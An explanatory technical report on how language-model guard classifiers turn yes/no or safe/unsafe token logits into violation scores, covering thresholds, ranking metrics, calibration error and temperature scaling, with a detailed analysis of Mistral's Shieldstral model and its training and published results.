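# Scoring content against a written policy with a language model: violation probabilities, thresholds and calibration

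## What a violation score is and how it becomes a decision

Content moderation means deciding whether a post, message or image may stay where it was posted. Online platforms do this with human reviewers and automatic classifiers, and companies that run AI systems also screen what users type and what the systems reply. A large language model can do part of this work. Software gives the model the content and a written rule, called the policy. The model returns a violation score, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the content is more likely to break the policy. The software then compares the score with a threshold and allows the content, blocks it or sends it to a person. A guard model is a model whose job is to judge users' posts, or the inputs and outputs of another AI system, against safety rules.

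A violation score depends on both the content and the policy. For example, X permits sexually explicit photos that consenting adults made and the poster has labelled as adult material, while some Reddit communities restrict sexual content and want posts fit for a general audience. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this contrast to show why one fixed verdict cannot serve every platform. A good model might give such a post a score of 0.05 under X's rule and give the same post 0.95 under a strict community's rule.

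Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a study from Meta, define the task as estimating the probability that content C violates policy P. The model's input, q, joins an instruction, the policy and the content into one text. With y = 1 standing for a violation and τ for the threshold, the system acts when

$$P(y = 1 \mid q) \ge \tau$$

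The Meta team sets τ on a validation set, labelled examples that the model did not train on. The right value depends on how much each kind of error harms the operator. A system with a review queue needs two thresholds. For example, it might block everything that scores 0.95 or higher and send everything between 0.60 and 0.95 to a person.

### From fixed categories to written policies

For most of the past decade, a website that used a scoring service could not supply its own policy. The best-known service was Perspective API, launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. It took a short text and returned scores between 0 and 1 for toxicity and related attributes such as threat and insult. Jigsaw set the definitions, and defined a toxic comment as a rude or unreasonable one that was likely to drive people out of a discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues,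 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Other companies also built services with fixed categories. OpenAI's moderation endpoint covers categories such as harassment and self-harm, and Microsoft grades text and images in four categories. A customer who disagreed with a definition could do little except change the threshold. Even then, the same threshold could start to give different results, because Jigsaw retrained its model without version numbers. The review reports that after one such change, 49% fewer prompts in a standard set counted as toxic when they were rescored.

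Language models that follow instructions made it possible to put the policy in the prompt. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis, classes gpt-oss-safeguard from OpenAI, Granite Guardian from IBM and ShieldGemma from Google as "bring-your-own policy" models. For gpt-oss-safeguard, the firm wrote a short policy with definitions, a list of violations, an exemption for benign mentions of sensitive topics and six worked examples. An operator can edit any part of such a policy and run the same model again. Some customers of the forum software Discourse already use a prompted language model that they can adapt to each community, according to a reply in the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives lower demand for a standalone tool as one reason for closing Perspective,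 which stays in service until December 31, 2026. However, a model that accepts a policy may not follow it. Artificial Analysis used the same policy texts for all three of its datasets, so its results cannot show whether different wording would have changed the verdicts.

### From tokens to a number

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

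For a violation score, two tokens are enough. The prompt asks for a one-word verdict, say "unsafe" or "safe", and the software reads the logits of those two words at the point where the verdict is due. It then applies the softmax to the pair alone:

$$p_{\text{unsafe}} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{unsafe}} - z_{\text{safe}})}}$$

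Ding and colleagues use the form on the left. Dividing top and bottom by the numerator gives the form on the right, which is the logistic function of the difference between the two logits. The score depends only on that difference, so logits of 6.4 and 5.0 give the same score as logits of 1.4 and 0, which is 1/(1 + 0.247), or about 0.80. A difference of 0 gives 0.50, and a difference of −1.4 gives 0.20. The curve flattens towards its ends, so raising the difference from 5 to 7 moves the score only from 0.993 to 0.999.

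Applying the softmax to only two tokens discards the probability the model assigned to all the others. If the model assigned 8% to "unsafe", 2% to "safe" and 90% to words that would begin an explanation, the score would still be 0.80. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same step for other pairs of answers, such as "yes" and "no" or "harmful" and "unharmful".

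The arithmetic guarantees that the two numbers lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, but not that 80 of every 100 items with a score of 0.80 are violations. That depends on how the developers trained the model and what content it scores, and the only way to find out is to count the violations among items with that score. OpenAI once told users of its moderation endpoint that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities", a statement preserved in a forum post, *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*. OpenAI now describes each score as the model's confidence that the input contains content in the category, and says that custom policies built on the scores may need recalibration as it upgrades the model.

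### What the score is a probability of

Most evaluations count an item as a violation if the makers of the dataset labeled it as one. This recorded verdict is called the reference label. A score of 0.8 should then mean that 80% of items with that score have the reference label "violation".

It could also mean that eight of ten reviewers would say yes, which is a different quantity because reviewers often disagree. In the survey behind *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of comments. Training does not remove the disagreement. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, gave five trained annotators the same 1,000 tweets and the same definition of toxicity. One found 12 toxic tweets and another found 103.

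Consider a post that 60% of qualified reviewers would call a violation. If the score represents the share of reviewers, the correct score is 0.60. If the reference label is the majority vote of five randomly drawn reviewers, the label is "violation" with probability 0.68. If the policy's author decides the case, the label is either 1 or 0. A model that is well calibrated for one of these targets can be miscalibrated for the others, so a claim of calibration means little without a stated target.

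Severity measures how bad the content is. It is the easiest quantity to confuse with probability because vendors often put both on the same scale. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide to the Gemini API, compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first sentence might be more likely to count as unsafe, while a reader might find the second more severe. Google's cloud service returns both scores, and one sample response in Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* has a probability score of 0.95 for dangerous content and a severity score of 0.43. By default, filters set through the API use both scores, while filters set in the web console use only the probability. Amazon's cloud service reports severity for its content filters, in steps of 0.2, and AWS's *Score definitions* states that the number is a property of the content, not the model's certainty. An operator who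 kept a threshold of 0.8 when switching between the two vendors would be enforcing a different rule.

Calibration in this report's sense does not apply to severity, because there is no frequency to compare it with. Ding and colleagues call FlexGuard's 0-to-100 risk score "calibrated", but they mean that it tracks a rubric with five 20-point tiers, from benign to extreme, and agrees with the safe and unsafe labels in the training data. A score of 80 therefore does not mean an 80% probability. A deployment with strict rules sets the threshold at 20, a moderate one at 40 and a loose one at 60. This design is sensible for a platform whose rules differ mainly in strictness.

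Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Perspective's score does not correspond to prevalence, severity or agreement among annotators. Jigsaw normalised the score against a dataset that was half toxic, unlike any real stream of comments.

### How well the scores rank content

The table below lists ten invented posts in order of score. The reference labels mark five as violations. In each row, the last three columns show what happens if the threshold is set at that row's score, so that the system flags that post and every post above it.

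| Post | Score | Reference label | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | violation | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.92 | violation | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.85 | violation | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.81 | permitted | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| E | 0.64 | violation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| F | 0.55 | permitted | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| G | 0.33 | permitted | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
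| H | 0.21 | violation | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| I | 0.12 | permitted | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| J | 0.04 | permitted | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags posts A to F. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are real violations, here four of six, or 0.67. Recall is the share of real violations that the system flags, here four of five, or 0.80. The false positive rate is the share of permitted posts that the system flags, here two of five, or 0.40. Some authors prefer specificity, which is 1 minus the false positive rate.

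F1 combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.73 here. The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers, so a system with a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.1 has an F1 of only 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.55.

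An F1 score applies to one threshold and one set of labels, and it can change considerably when the policy changes. Ding and colleagues built a test set of 4,000 items with labels for a strict, a moderate and a loose regime, and chose a new threshold for each guard model in each regime. Even with these new thresholds, the F1 of Qwen3Guard, a guard model built on Alibaba's Qwen, fell by 19.2% between the strict regime and the loose one when it judged users' prompts. A likely reason is that a model trained to distinguish harmless content from everything else scores both moderately bad and extremely bad content near 1, so no threshold can separate them.

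Two other measures are computed across thresholds. PRAUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted for every row of the table. One common way to compute it is to average the precision at the rows that hold violations, which gives (1.00 + 1.00 + 1.00 + 0.80 + 0.625) / 5, or about 0.89. R@P90 is the recall when the threshold is set for a precision of 90%. With only ten posts, no row has exactly that precision, so R@P90 is the highest recall among the rows with at least 90% precision, which is 0.60 at post C.

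The two metrics can diverge because R@P90 depends so heavily on the highest-scoring posts. If post D had a score of 0.60 instead of 0.81, PRAUC would rise only from 0.89 to about 0.93, while R@P90 would rise from 0.60 to 0.80. For an operator that blocks content automatically, a few permitted posts with very high scores matter more than poor ordering among the middle scores.

PRAUC and R@P90 depend only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score in the table would leave both unchanged, even though post D would drop from 0.81 to 0.66 and post F from 0.55 to 0.30. So neither can be used to check whether a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of violation. Precision, and therefore PRAUC, also changes with the base rate, the share of content in a stream that violates the policy.

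### Whether 0.8 means 80%

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Liu, Huang and colleagues write the condition for a predicted label ŷ, a true label y and a confidence p̂ as

$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

With a finite number of examples nobody can check this at every value of p, so researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

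$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, and N is the total number of predictions. Each bin contributes the gap between its accuracy and its average confidence, weighted by its share of the predictions.

Suppose a model gives 100 verdicts. Its confidence is 0.95 for 50 of them, and 40 of those are right, so its accuracy is 0.80 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. Its confidence is 0.75 for another 30, and 21 are right, so the gap is 0.05. Its confidence is 0.55 for the last 20, and 11 are right, so the gap is zero. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the verdicts, which gives 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.09. This is often written as 9% in papers.

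The confidence in this formula is confidence in the verdict, whether that verdict is "violation" or "permitted". A violation score of 0.1 therefore counts as a confidence of 0.9 that the content is permitted, which can hide errors in the scores. Imagine 50 posts with a score of 0.9, of which 40 are violations, and 50 posts with a score of 0.1, of which none are. Both scores are too high, since the actual violation rates are 80% and 0%. But all 100 verdicts fall in the same bin, with a confidence of 0.9 and 90 right answers, so the ECE is zero. Checking whether a violation score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of a violation requires binning the violation scores themselves and comparing the average score in each bin with its share of violations.

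An average can also hide the most damaging mistakes. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) therefore reports both ECE and the share of examples that a guard model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence.

### Ranking without calibration, and the reverse

A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless. *Why model calibration matters and how to achieve it* (Richardson and Pospisil, 2021) gives the example of a mailbox in which 10% of messages are spam and a model that gives every message a score of 0.1. The model is perfectly calibrated because exactly 10% of the messages with that score are spam, but it does nothing to separate spam from other messages. A second model, which gives a score of 0.01 to messages from known senders and 0.4 to messages from unknown ones, can be just as well calibrated and also helps identify which messages are likely to be spam.

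The difference shows up in the mean squared gap between the score and the outcome (1 for spam, 0 for anything else). Richardson and Pospisil write this loss as calibration error minus sharpness, plus a constant that depends on the base rate. Sharpness measures how far the predictions spread around the base rate after correction for miscalibration. In the mailbox the constant is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The model that always answers 0.1 has no calibration error and no sharpness, so its loss is 0.09. The second model matches the base rate only if 10 of every 13 messages come from known senders, which gives it a sharpness of 0.027 and a loss of 0.063.

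A model can also separate violations from permitted posts perfectly and still be poorly calibrated. If it gives every violation a score of 0.30 and every permitted post a score of 0.20, a threshold of 0.25 separates them without error and PRAUC is 1. But every post that scores 0.30 is a violation, when a calibrated score would mean that about 30% of them were. An operator who set the threshold at 0.5 by default would catch none of them.

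Real classifiers show milder forms of this. Vidgen and colleagues tested Perspective on tweets directed at candidates in the UK's 2017 general election, labelled by the majority vote of five annotators. Perspective ranked the tweets well. The area under its receiver operating characteristic curve was 0.899, so a randomly chosen toxic tweet scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 90% of the time. But a score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of toxicity of only about 0.2. Among the newer guard models in *Safety Reconstructed*, Qwen3Guard has a high PRAUC but a substantially higher ECE and more overconfident errors than LLaDA-Guard, the model the paper introduces.

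An operator who only wants to flag the worst content can use uncalibrated scores and choose the threshold from labelled data. Scores need to be calibrated if they are used in arithmetic, such as adding them up to estimate how much abuse a politician receives. If 50 tweets each have a calibrated 0.2 probability of being toxic, about 10 of them should be toxic. Vidgen and colleagues found that adding up Perspective's raw scores would inflate the estimate.

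Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking, because scores can be adjusted without changing their order. The simplest such repair for language models is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by one number, T, fitted on labelled examples. With T = 2, the logit difference of 1.4 becomes 0.7, and the score drops from 0.80 to 0.67. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), a guard model that outputs only a label had an ECE of 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models as moderators, temperature scaling lowered every model's calibration error without changing any predicted labels.

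Dividing both logits by T doesn't change which is larger, so no score crosses 0.5 and the labels stay the same. An operator using any other threshold has to adjust it to keep the same decisions. With T = 2, for example, a threshold left at 0.80 flags only content whose original score was at least 0.94, so recall may drop even though the policy is the same.

Recalibration also needs new labels. Vidgen and colleagues collected annotations for 1,000 tweets per classifier, and recalibration reduced the mean squared error of Perspective's scores on held-out tweets from 0.25 to 0.06. Their corrected curve for Perspective was most uncertain between about 0.5 and 0.8, where the annotators disagreed most.

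## Shieldstral: reading the score from a yes or no token

Shieldstral is a guard model that Mistral released on August 4, 2026. The operator phrases the policy as a yes-or-no question, and the violation score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no" at the first token of the answer. Mistral presents Shieldstral as a 3-billion-parameter model, although *Shieldstral 1.0* (Mistral, 2026) lists 3.8 billion. The model fits on one 16 GB graphics card. Anyone may download the weights, run the model and read the logits behind a verdict.

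### Llama Guard and ShieldGemma

The method goes back to Meta's Llama Guard. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) labelled 13,997 prompts and responses and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three quarters of them. The model's input contains a numbered list of forbidden categories with descriptions, followed by the conversation to judge. The first token of its output is "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that token is the score.

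A model trained this way could learn to ignore the list and flag anything unpleasant. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues sometimes removed all the violated categories from an example's prompt and relabelled the example "safe". A request for bomb-making instructions would then count as safe under a policy that mentioned only sexual content. They tested Llama Guard on 1,680 texts that OpenAI had labelled under its own categories. Its PRAUC was 0.837 with Meta's categories in the prompt, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 with OpenAI's plus two to four examples for each category. The policy text therefore affected the ranking, but most of the gain came from the examples.

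Google's ShieldGemma moved closer to the present design. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, put a single safety principle in each prompt, asked whether the content violated it, and trained models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters to begin the answer with "Yes" or "No". Their formula for the score has two adjustable constants:

$$p = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

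LL(Yes) is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to "Yes", and T is the temperature. The constant α pulls the score towards 0.5, most strongly when the model gives little probability to either word. With T = 1 and α = 0.1, a model that gives 80% to "Yes" and 20% to "No" gets a score of 0.75. One that gives 8% to "Yes", 2% to "No" and the rest to other words gets 0.60. The plain two-token softmax gives 0.80 in both cases. Zeng and colleagues set α to 0 and T to 1 for their published results, which reduces the formula to the plain softmax.

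Zeng and colleagues also reported each model's best F1, meaning the F1 at the threshold that gave the highest score on the test set. For the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma model, this was 82.1% on OpenAI's texts and 69.4% on ToxicChat, a set of prompts that people typed into a real chatbot. *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, Mistral's model card for the newer classifier, reports 78.6% and 62.4% for the same ShieldGemma model at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Differences in prompts or samples may explain some of the drop, but a fixed threshold can't give a higher F1 than the best threshold on the same data. Zeng and colleagues recommended that customers adjust the threshold to their use.

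Results at a threshold of 0.5 also vary between testers. Mozilla.ai distributes a wrapper that applies the softmax to ShieldGemma's "Yes" and "No" logits and uses a threshold of 0.5 by default. Its documentation page, *ShieldGemma*, reports an F1 of 80.2% on the WildGuardMix dataset, while Mistral reports 46.0% for prompts from WildGuardTest, the test portion of that dataset. The 34-point gap means that these results depend on the test setup as well as the model. The two tests may have used different model sizes, policies and samples.

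### One request, step by step

A Shieldstral request starts with a fixed system message, which tells the model to judge the document by the query and the instruction and to answer only "yes" or "no". The operator then fills in three fields. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, a tutorial with working code, uses these values:

- **Instruct** describes the setting and the strictness. Here it casts the model as a strict safety moderator and adds "Apply a low tolerance threshold."
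- **Query** is the policy: "Does this content promote physical violence?"
- **Document** is the content: "How can I hurt someone without being caught?"

The model runs this text through its layers once, in a single forward pass, and the software applies the softmax to the logits of "yes" and "no". In the tutorial, the question about hurting someone scores 0.986, a logit difference of about 4.25. With the same instruction and query, a question about exercises for core strength scores 0.003, a difference of about −5.8. The default threshold is 0.5, so the system flags the first question and passes the second. The two logits are equal at a score of 0.5, so the default decision depends only on which of the two words the model gives the higher probability.

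Mistral's code uses log-probabilities instead of logits, which gives the same score because a log-probability is the logit minus the same constant for every token. The code requests only the 20 most likely tokens and searches them for "yes", "no" and close variants such as "yes" with a full stop. In the version for vLLM, a program for serving models, a missing word gets a log-probability of −10. If both words are missing, the score is exactly 0.5, and the content passes because the code flags only scores above the threshold. The version for the Transformers library substitutes minus one billion, so the same case causes a division-by-zero error. Fine-tuning makes this case unlikely, but an operator who changes the system message should check for it.

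The tutorial also asks the model three questions about a message that calls someone an idiot and warns that they will get what's coming to them. The scores are 0.007 for hate speech against a protected group, 0.998 for harassment and 0.798 for threats. They need not add up to 1, because each comes from a separate request and a message can break several rules or none.

An operator with several policies has to decide how to combine the scores. Inan et al. and Zeng et al. both took the highest score across categories when they needed a single verdict. Even if every score is calibrated, the highest one tends to underestimate the probability that the content violates at least one policy. If three policies each get 0.30, the probability of at least one violation can range from 0.30, if the violations always occur together, to 0.90, if they never do. It is 0.66 if they are independent. For a quick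 overall check, Mistral suggests listing all the categories in the instruction and asking once whether the content is unsafe. For more detailed results, it advises using one policy per query.

The meaning of a high score also depends on how the operator phrases the question. Shieldstral can check whether an assistant refused a request, in which case "yes" may be the desirable answer. About 30% of the queries Mistral generated for its image training data were inverted, for example by asking whether an image is safe from violence. With such a query, blocking every image that scores above 0.5 would block the harmless ones.

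### How Mistral trained it

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) starts from Ministral 3B, a small general-purpose language model. Each training example has the same three fields as a request, plus a one-token answer. Training minimizes cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token. If the correct token is "yes" and the model gives it a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. If the model gives it 0.1, the loss is 2.30.

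They computed this loss over the whole vocabulary, while the score uses only two tokens. The two fit together because the loss splits into two parts. Write M for the total probability of "yes" and "no", and s for the score. The probability of "yes" is then M × s, so

$$-\ln P(\text{yes}) = -\ln M - \ln s$$

The first part shrinks as the model moves probability from other words to "yes" and "no". The second is the ordinary loss for a two-way classifier with score s.

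The team assembled about 54.1 million examples: 45.2 million from public text datasets, 4.4 million generated by a language model, and 4.5 million with images. Public datasets use different categories and standards, so the team used a separate conversion program for each one. The program turned the labels into yes-or-no questions and drew an instruction at random from a pool of paraphrases. The instructions were strict for datasets of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules), moderate for general hate speech and toxicity, and lenient for data about response quality. Shieldstral could therefore learn to associate words such as "strict" and "low tolerance" with labels that count borderline content as a violation.

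To make the answer depend on the question, Calvi and colleagues paired the same content with several questions. A violent post might appear with "Is this message unsafe?" and "Does this content promote violence?", both answered "yes", and with a question about a category it does not violate, answered "no". A post that attacks one group might appear with a question about another group. This extends the relabelling in Llama Guard, where an unsafe text became "safe" when the category it violated was removed from the list. Because a post violates few categories, the method produces far more "no" answers than "yes" answers. To compensate, the team copied each positive example k times with new wording.

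Public datasets rarely distinguish between closely related rules, so the team also used a language model to write harder pairs. The team gave the model a harmless text and two sibling categories, such as two kinds of violence. The model rewrote the text to violate one category but not the other, and wrote a question about each. In one published example, the rewritten text encourages someone to burn a place down while the people inside sleep. The answer is "yes" to a question about glorifying physical violence and "no" to a question about the sibling category. A model that reacts only to how alarming a text is cannot get both answers right. The categories form a hierarchy of 11 broad classes and 73 narrow ones. A text that violates a narrow category also violates the broader ones above it, so each such text supplied further "yes" examples.

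The final model combines three checkpoints, which are saved sets of weights. One was trained on public data alone, and another on both public and generated data. The third is Mistral's ordinary instruction-following version of the 3B model. The team merged them with coefficients of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 using spherical linear interpolation, which moves between two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line. They did not train the model further after the merge.

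### Results at a threshold of 0.5

Shieldstral, a small model, has an average F1 of 84.9% on text safety benchmarks, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, OpenAI's policy-following model with 20 billion parameters. Calvi and colleagues kept all test examples out of the training data. They ran Shieldstral at a threshold of 0.5 and gpt-oss-safeguard at its highest reasoning setting. Shieldstral needs only a single token, while gpt-oss-safeguard at that setting writes a long reasoning trace before its verdict.

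The average conceals large differences in both directions, as these F1 scores from Mistral's model card show:

| Benchmark | Content | Shieldstral | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis v2 | AI responses, English | 87.2 | 75.2 |
| ToxicChat | chatbot prompts, English | 84.1 | 79.8 |
| PolyGuard | prompts in 17 languages | 84.6 | 83.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | short texts, English | 81.4 | 84.0 |
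| RTP-LX | prompts in 28 languages | 70.3 | 83.9 |

Shieldstral's largest lead in the table is on Aegis v2, where the conditions favour it because the team used validation data from that dataset to compare merges. Its largest deficit is on multilingual prompts. Its F1 on Indonesian prompts is 55.5%, against 78.5% for gpt-oss-safeguard, while on English prompts it leads by 91.4% to 87.7%. On these scores, Shieldstral is the better choice for an English-language product and gpt-oss-safeguard is better for Indonesian-speaking users, a difference the average doesn't show.

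To test the classifier on unseen policies, Calvi and colleagues designed a second set of categories with different names and boundaries. It had 12 broad classes, 26 subcategories and 52 narrow categories, each with one fixed question. A language model wrote one text that violated the target category and another that violated only its sibling category, and the classifier answered the target's question for both. For example, it was asked about deliberate physical harm for a text about an assault and for one about a kidnapping, and the correct answer for the kidnapping was "no". The team generated and checked the test set with different language models from those used for the training data.

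On this test, gpt-oss-safeguard reached an F1 of 94.1% and Shieldstral 91.3%. The larger model also received a written policy for each category, while Shieldstral received a one-line question, so the gap can't be attributed to size or reasoning alone. The results again varied by topic. Shieldstral led 93.9% to 65.0% on attacks against groups and trailed 74.4% to 91.1% on state security. ShieldGemma, which is two years older, beat Shieldstral on some narrow categories, including physical violence (93.6% to 87.8%), but scored far lower on others, such as erotic content (39.2% to 94.2%).

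The categories are "unseen" only in the sense that no narrow category exactly matches a training category. Of the 12 broad classes, 10 have a loose counterpart in the training data. The policies are also single questions about familiar harms, whereas a platform's policy may run to several pages with definitions and exceptions. Other benchmarks test whether a score follows changes in such a policy.

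The team also measured what each stage of training contributed, using a separate validation set of the same kind. The last column below is calculated from the published figures.

| Checkpoint | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B before safety training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Public data | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 | about 32% |
| Public and generated data | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 | about 78% |
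| Merged model | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 | about 58% |

Part of the rise in F1 from 0 to 61.1% to 84.4% reflects the choice of metric rather than a better understanding of policies. The untrained model never output "yes" and still had an accuracy of 37.8%, so about 62% of the items were violations. Flagging every item would therefore give a precision of 62%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 77%. The checkpoint trained on public data has a lower F1 than that, even though more than nine in ten of its flags are correct, because it flags too few items at a threshold of 0.5.

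Adding the generated data moved the checkpoint from flagging too few items to flagging too many. Recall doubled, but the checkpoint now flagged about half of the items whose correct answer was "no". Some of this change could be a rise in all the scores, and lowering the threshold would have had the same effect without any training. The paper gives no precision-recall curve, so we can't tell how much of the change came from better ranking. The merged model is a clearer success because it beats the public-data checkpoint on both precision and recall. If the public-data checkpoint ranked the items equally well, it could match both figures at some other threshold, but at 0.5 it falls far short of them.

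### Whether the scores are calibrated

Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), the release announcement, promises "a calibrated yes/no probability from a single forward pass". Anyone with labelled data can test whether a probability is calibrated by checking how often items with that score are violations. The announcement also describes how the team would "calibrate strictness per source", and the technical paper calls one checkpoint well calibrated to standard benchmarks, but in both cases calibration refers to where the model sets the cutoff between "yes" and "no". A model can set that cutoff correctly and still give 0.99 to items that are violations only 80% of the time.

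Calvi and colleagues publish no evidence for the testable claim. Their main text reports F1, precision, recall and accuracy, with 0.5 as Shieldstral's threshold. The five appendices, which cover languages, categories, results by category and the prompts for generating data, contain no ECE, Brier score (the mean squared gap between score and outcome) or plot of scores against observed frequencies. The model card is worded more cautiously than the announcement and mentions only a "continuous confidence score". That caution is reasonable, since *Safety Reconstructed* measured average calibration errors of roughly 9% to 26% in 13 other guard models.

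There is a theoretical reason to hope for calibration. Suppose the training data contains many examples that the model cannot tell apart, and a share q of them have the answer "yes". If the model gives them all the score p, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -q\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

This function has its minimum at p = q, where its slope is zero. With q = 0.8, the average loss is 0.50 for a score of 0.80, 0.64 for an overconfident score of 0.95, and 0.69 for an underconfident score of 0.50. Cross-entropy is therefore lowest when the score equals the observed share, whereas maximizing F1 does not guarantee that the two match.

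The share in question is the share in the training data, however, and Mistral altered that share on purpose. If the team copies every positive example k times, the odds of "yes" among similar examples are multiplied by k:

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = k \cdot \frac{q}{1-q}$$

With k = 3, content that originally had a 25% chance of being a violation has a 50% chance in the copied data. A model that fits this data perfectly gives it a score of 0.50, so a threshold of 0.5 flags content whose true probability is 25% or higher. The copying adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the logit difference. The extra "no" examples from mismatched queries lower the score. The paper gives no value for k, so an outsider cannot calculate which effect is larger.

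Even an exact balance between violations and permitted content in training would not match an operator's traffic. If half of the training examples for a query are violations, a score of 0.50 correctly represents a 50% chance of a violation in that mixture. On a platform where 1% of posts break the rule, the same score would mean only about a 1% chance, assuming that violations and permitted posts otherwise look as they did in training. An operator who knows both base rates can adjust the scores for the difference.

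Mistral's label cleaning probably also made the scores more extreme. Mistral had a language model check the public datasets and removed examples where its verdict differed from the label. This removed mistakes, but also honest disagreement. Suppose 60% of annotators label a type of post a violation and 40% do not. If the checking model always answers "yes" for these posts, the filter deletes the 40% labeled "no", leaving only examples labeled "yes". The best score for such posts on the filtered data is then close to 1.00, although the share of annotators who would call them violations is still 0.60.

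The merge weakens the theoretical argument further, because the two safety checkpoints each minimised a loss on their own data, but no training step minimised the loss of the combined weights. The merged model has a higher F1 on the validation set than either safety checkpoint, but this F1 depends only on its verdicts at the 0.5 threshold, so it doesn't test the size of its scores.

The published precision and recall allow a partial check of calibration. For the public-data checkpoint, they imply that about 49% of the validation items scoring below 0.5 were violations. If the checkpoint were calibrated on this set, those items' scores would average about 0.49, so nearly all of them would lie just under the threshold. That is very unlikely for a model of this kind, so the checkpoint almost certainly underestimated the risk. For the merged model, the figures imply that 92% of the items above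 0.5 and about 21% of those below it were violations, so calibrated scores would average about 0.92 and 0.21 in the two groups. The permitted examples in Mistral's tutorial score between 0.002 and 0.018. They are easy cases, but if the model gives similar scores to the violations it misses in the validation set, it is badly overconfident there.

The score estimates the chance of a "yes" label given the content, the query and the instruction, so changing the instruction from "lenient" to "strict" can change the score even when the content and the rule stay the same. If the score is calibrated, 0.5 under a strict instruction would mean that strict annotators are evenly split, while 0.5 under a lenient instruction would mean that lenient annotators are, which presumably takes worse content. Mistral's tutorial also recommends a lower threshold, such as 0.3, for stricter enforcement. In its example,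 a child's request for a scary story about monsters that eat people scores 0.531 on a children's platform, so it is flagged at thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5 but not at 0.7. An operator who switches to a strict instruction and also lowers the threshold may tighten enforcement twice.

It is unclear how much the wording changes the score, because Calvi and colleagues did not test strict and lenient instructions on the same content. In the training data, strict wording appeared mainly with jailbreaks and images, and lenient wording with dialogue and response quality. The model may therefore have learned to be stricter or more lenient partly from the type of content instead of the instruction. If so, the word "strict" would affect the score of an ordinary forum post less than an operator expects.

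Operators can measure all of this on their own traffic if they keep the instruction and query fixed. Eisele (2026), in *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j*, built a small application with one policy for public customer support and another for an internal security lab. He kept the thresholds in configuration files and added an endpoint that returns the raw score, so that developers can compare scores with labelled examples before choosing a cutoff. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) trains small additional models to estimate whether verdicts from safety classifiers other than Shieldstral are correct. It fits the additional models' outputs to observed frequencies on labelled data and reverses a verdict at a threshold of 0.5. On examples held back from that fitting, the ECE was between 1.1% and 1.4%.

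## Nine guard models tested for calibration

Mistral has published no calibration figures for Shieldstral, but researchers have measured other guard models that take their scores from a pair of tokens. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu et al., October 2024, revised 2025) made the first systematic measurement, testing nine open models on twelve public datasets. Its figures describe models from 2023 and 2024, most of which have successors.

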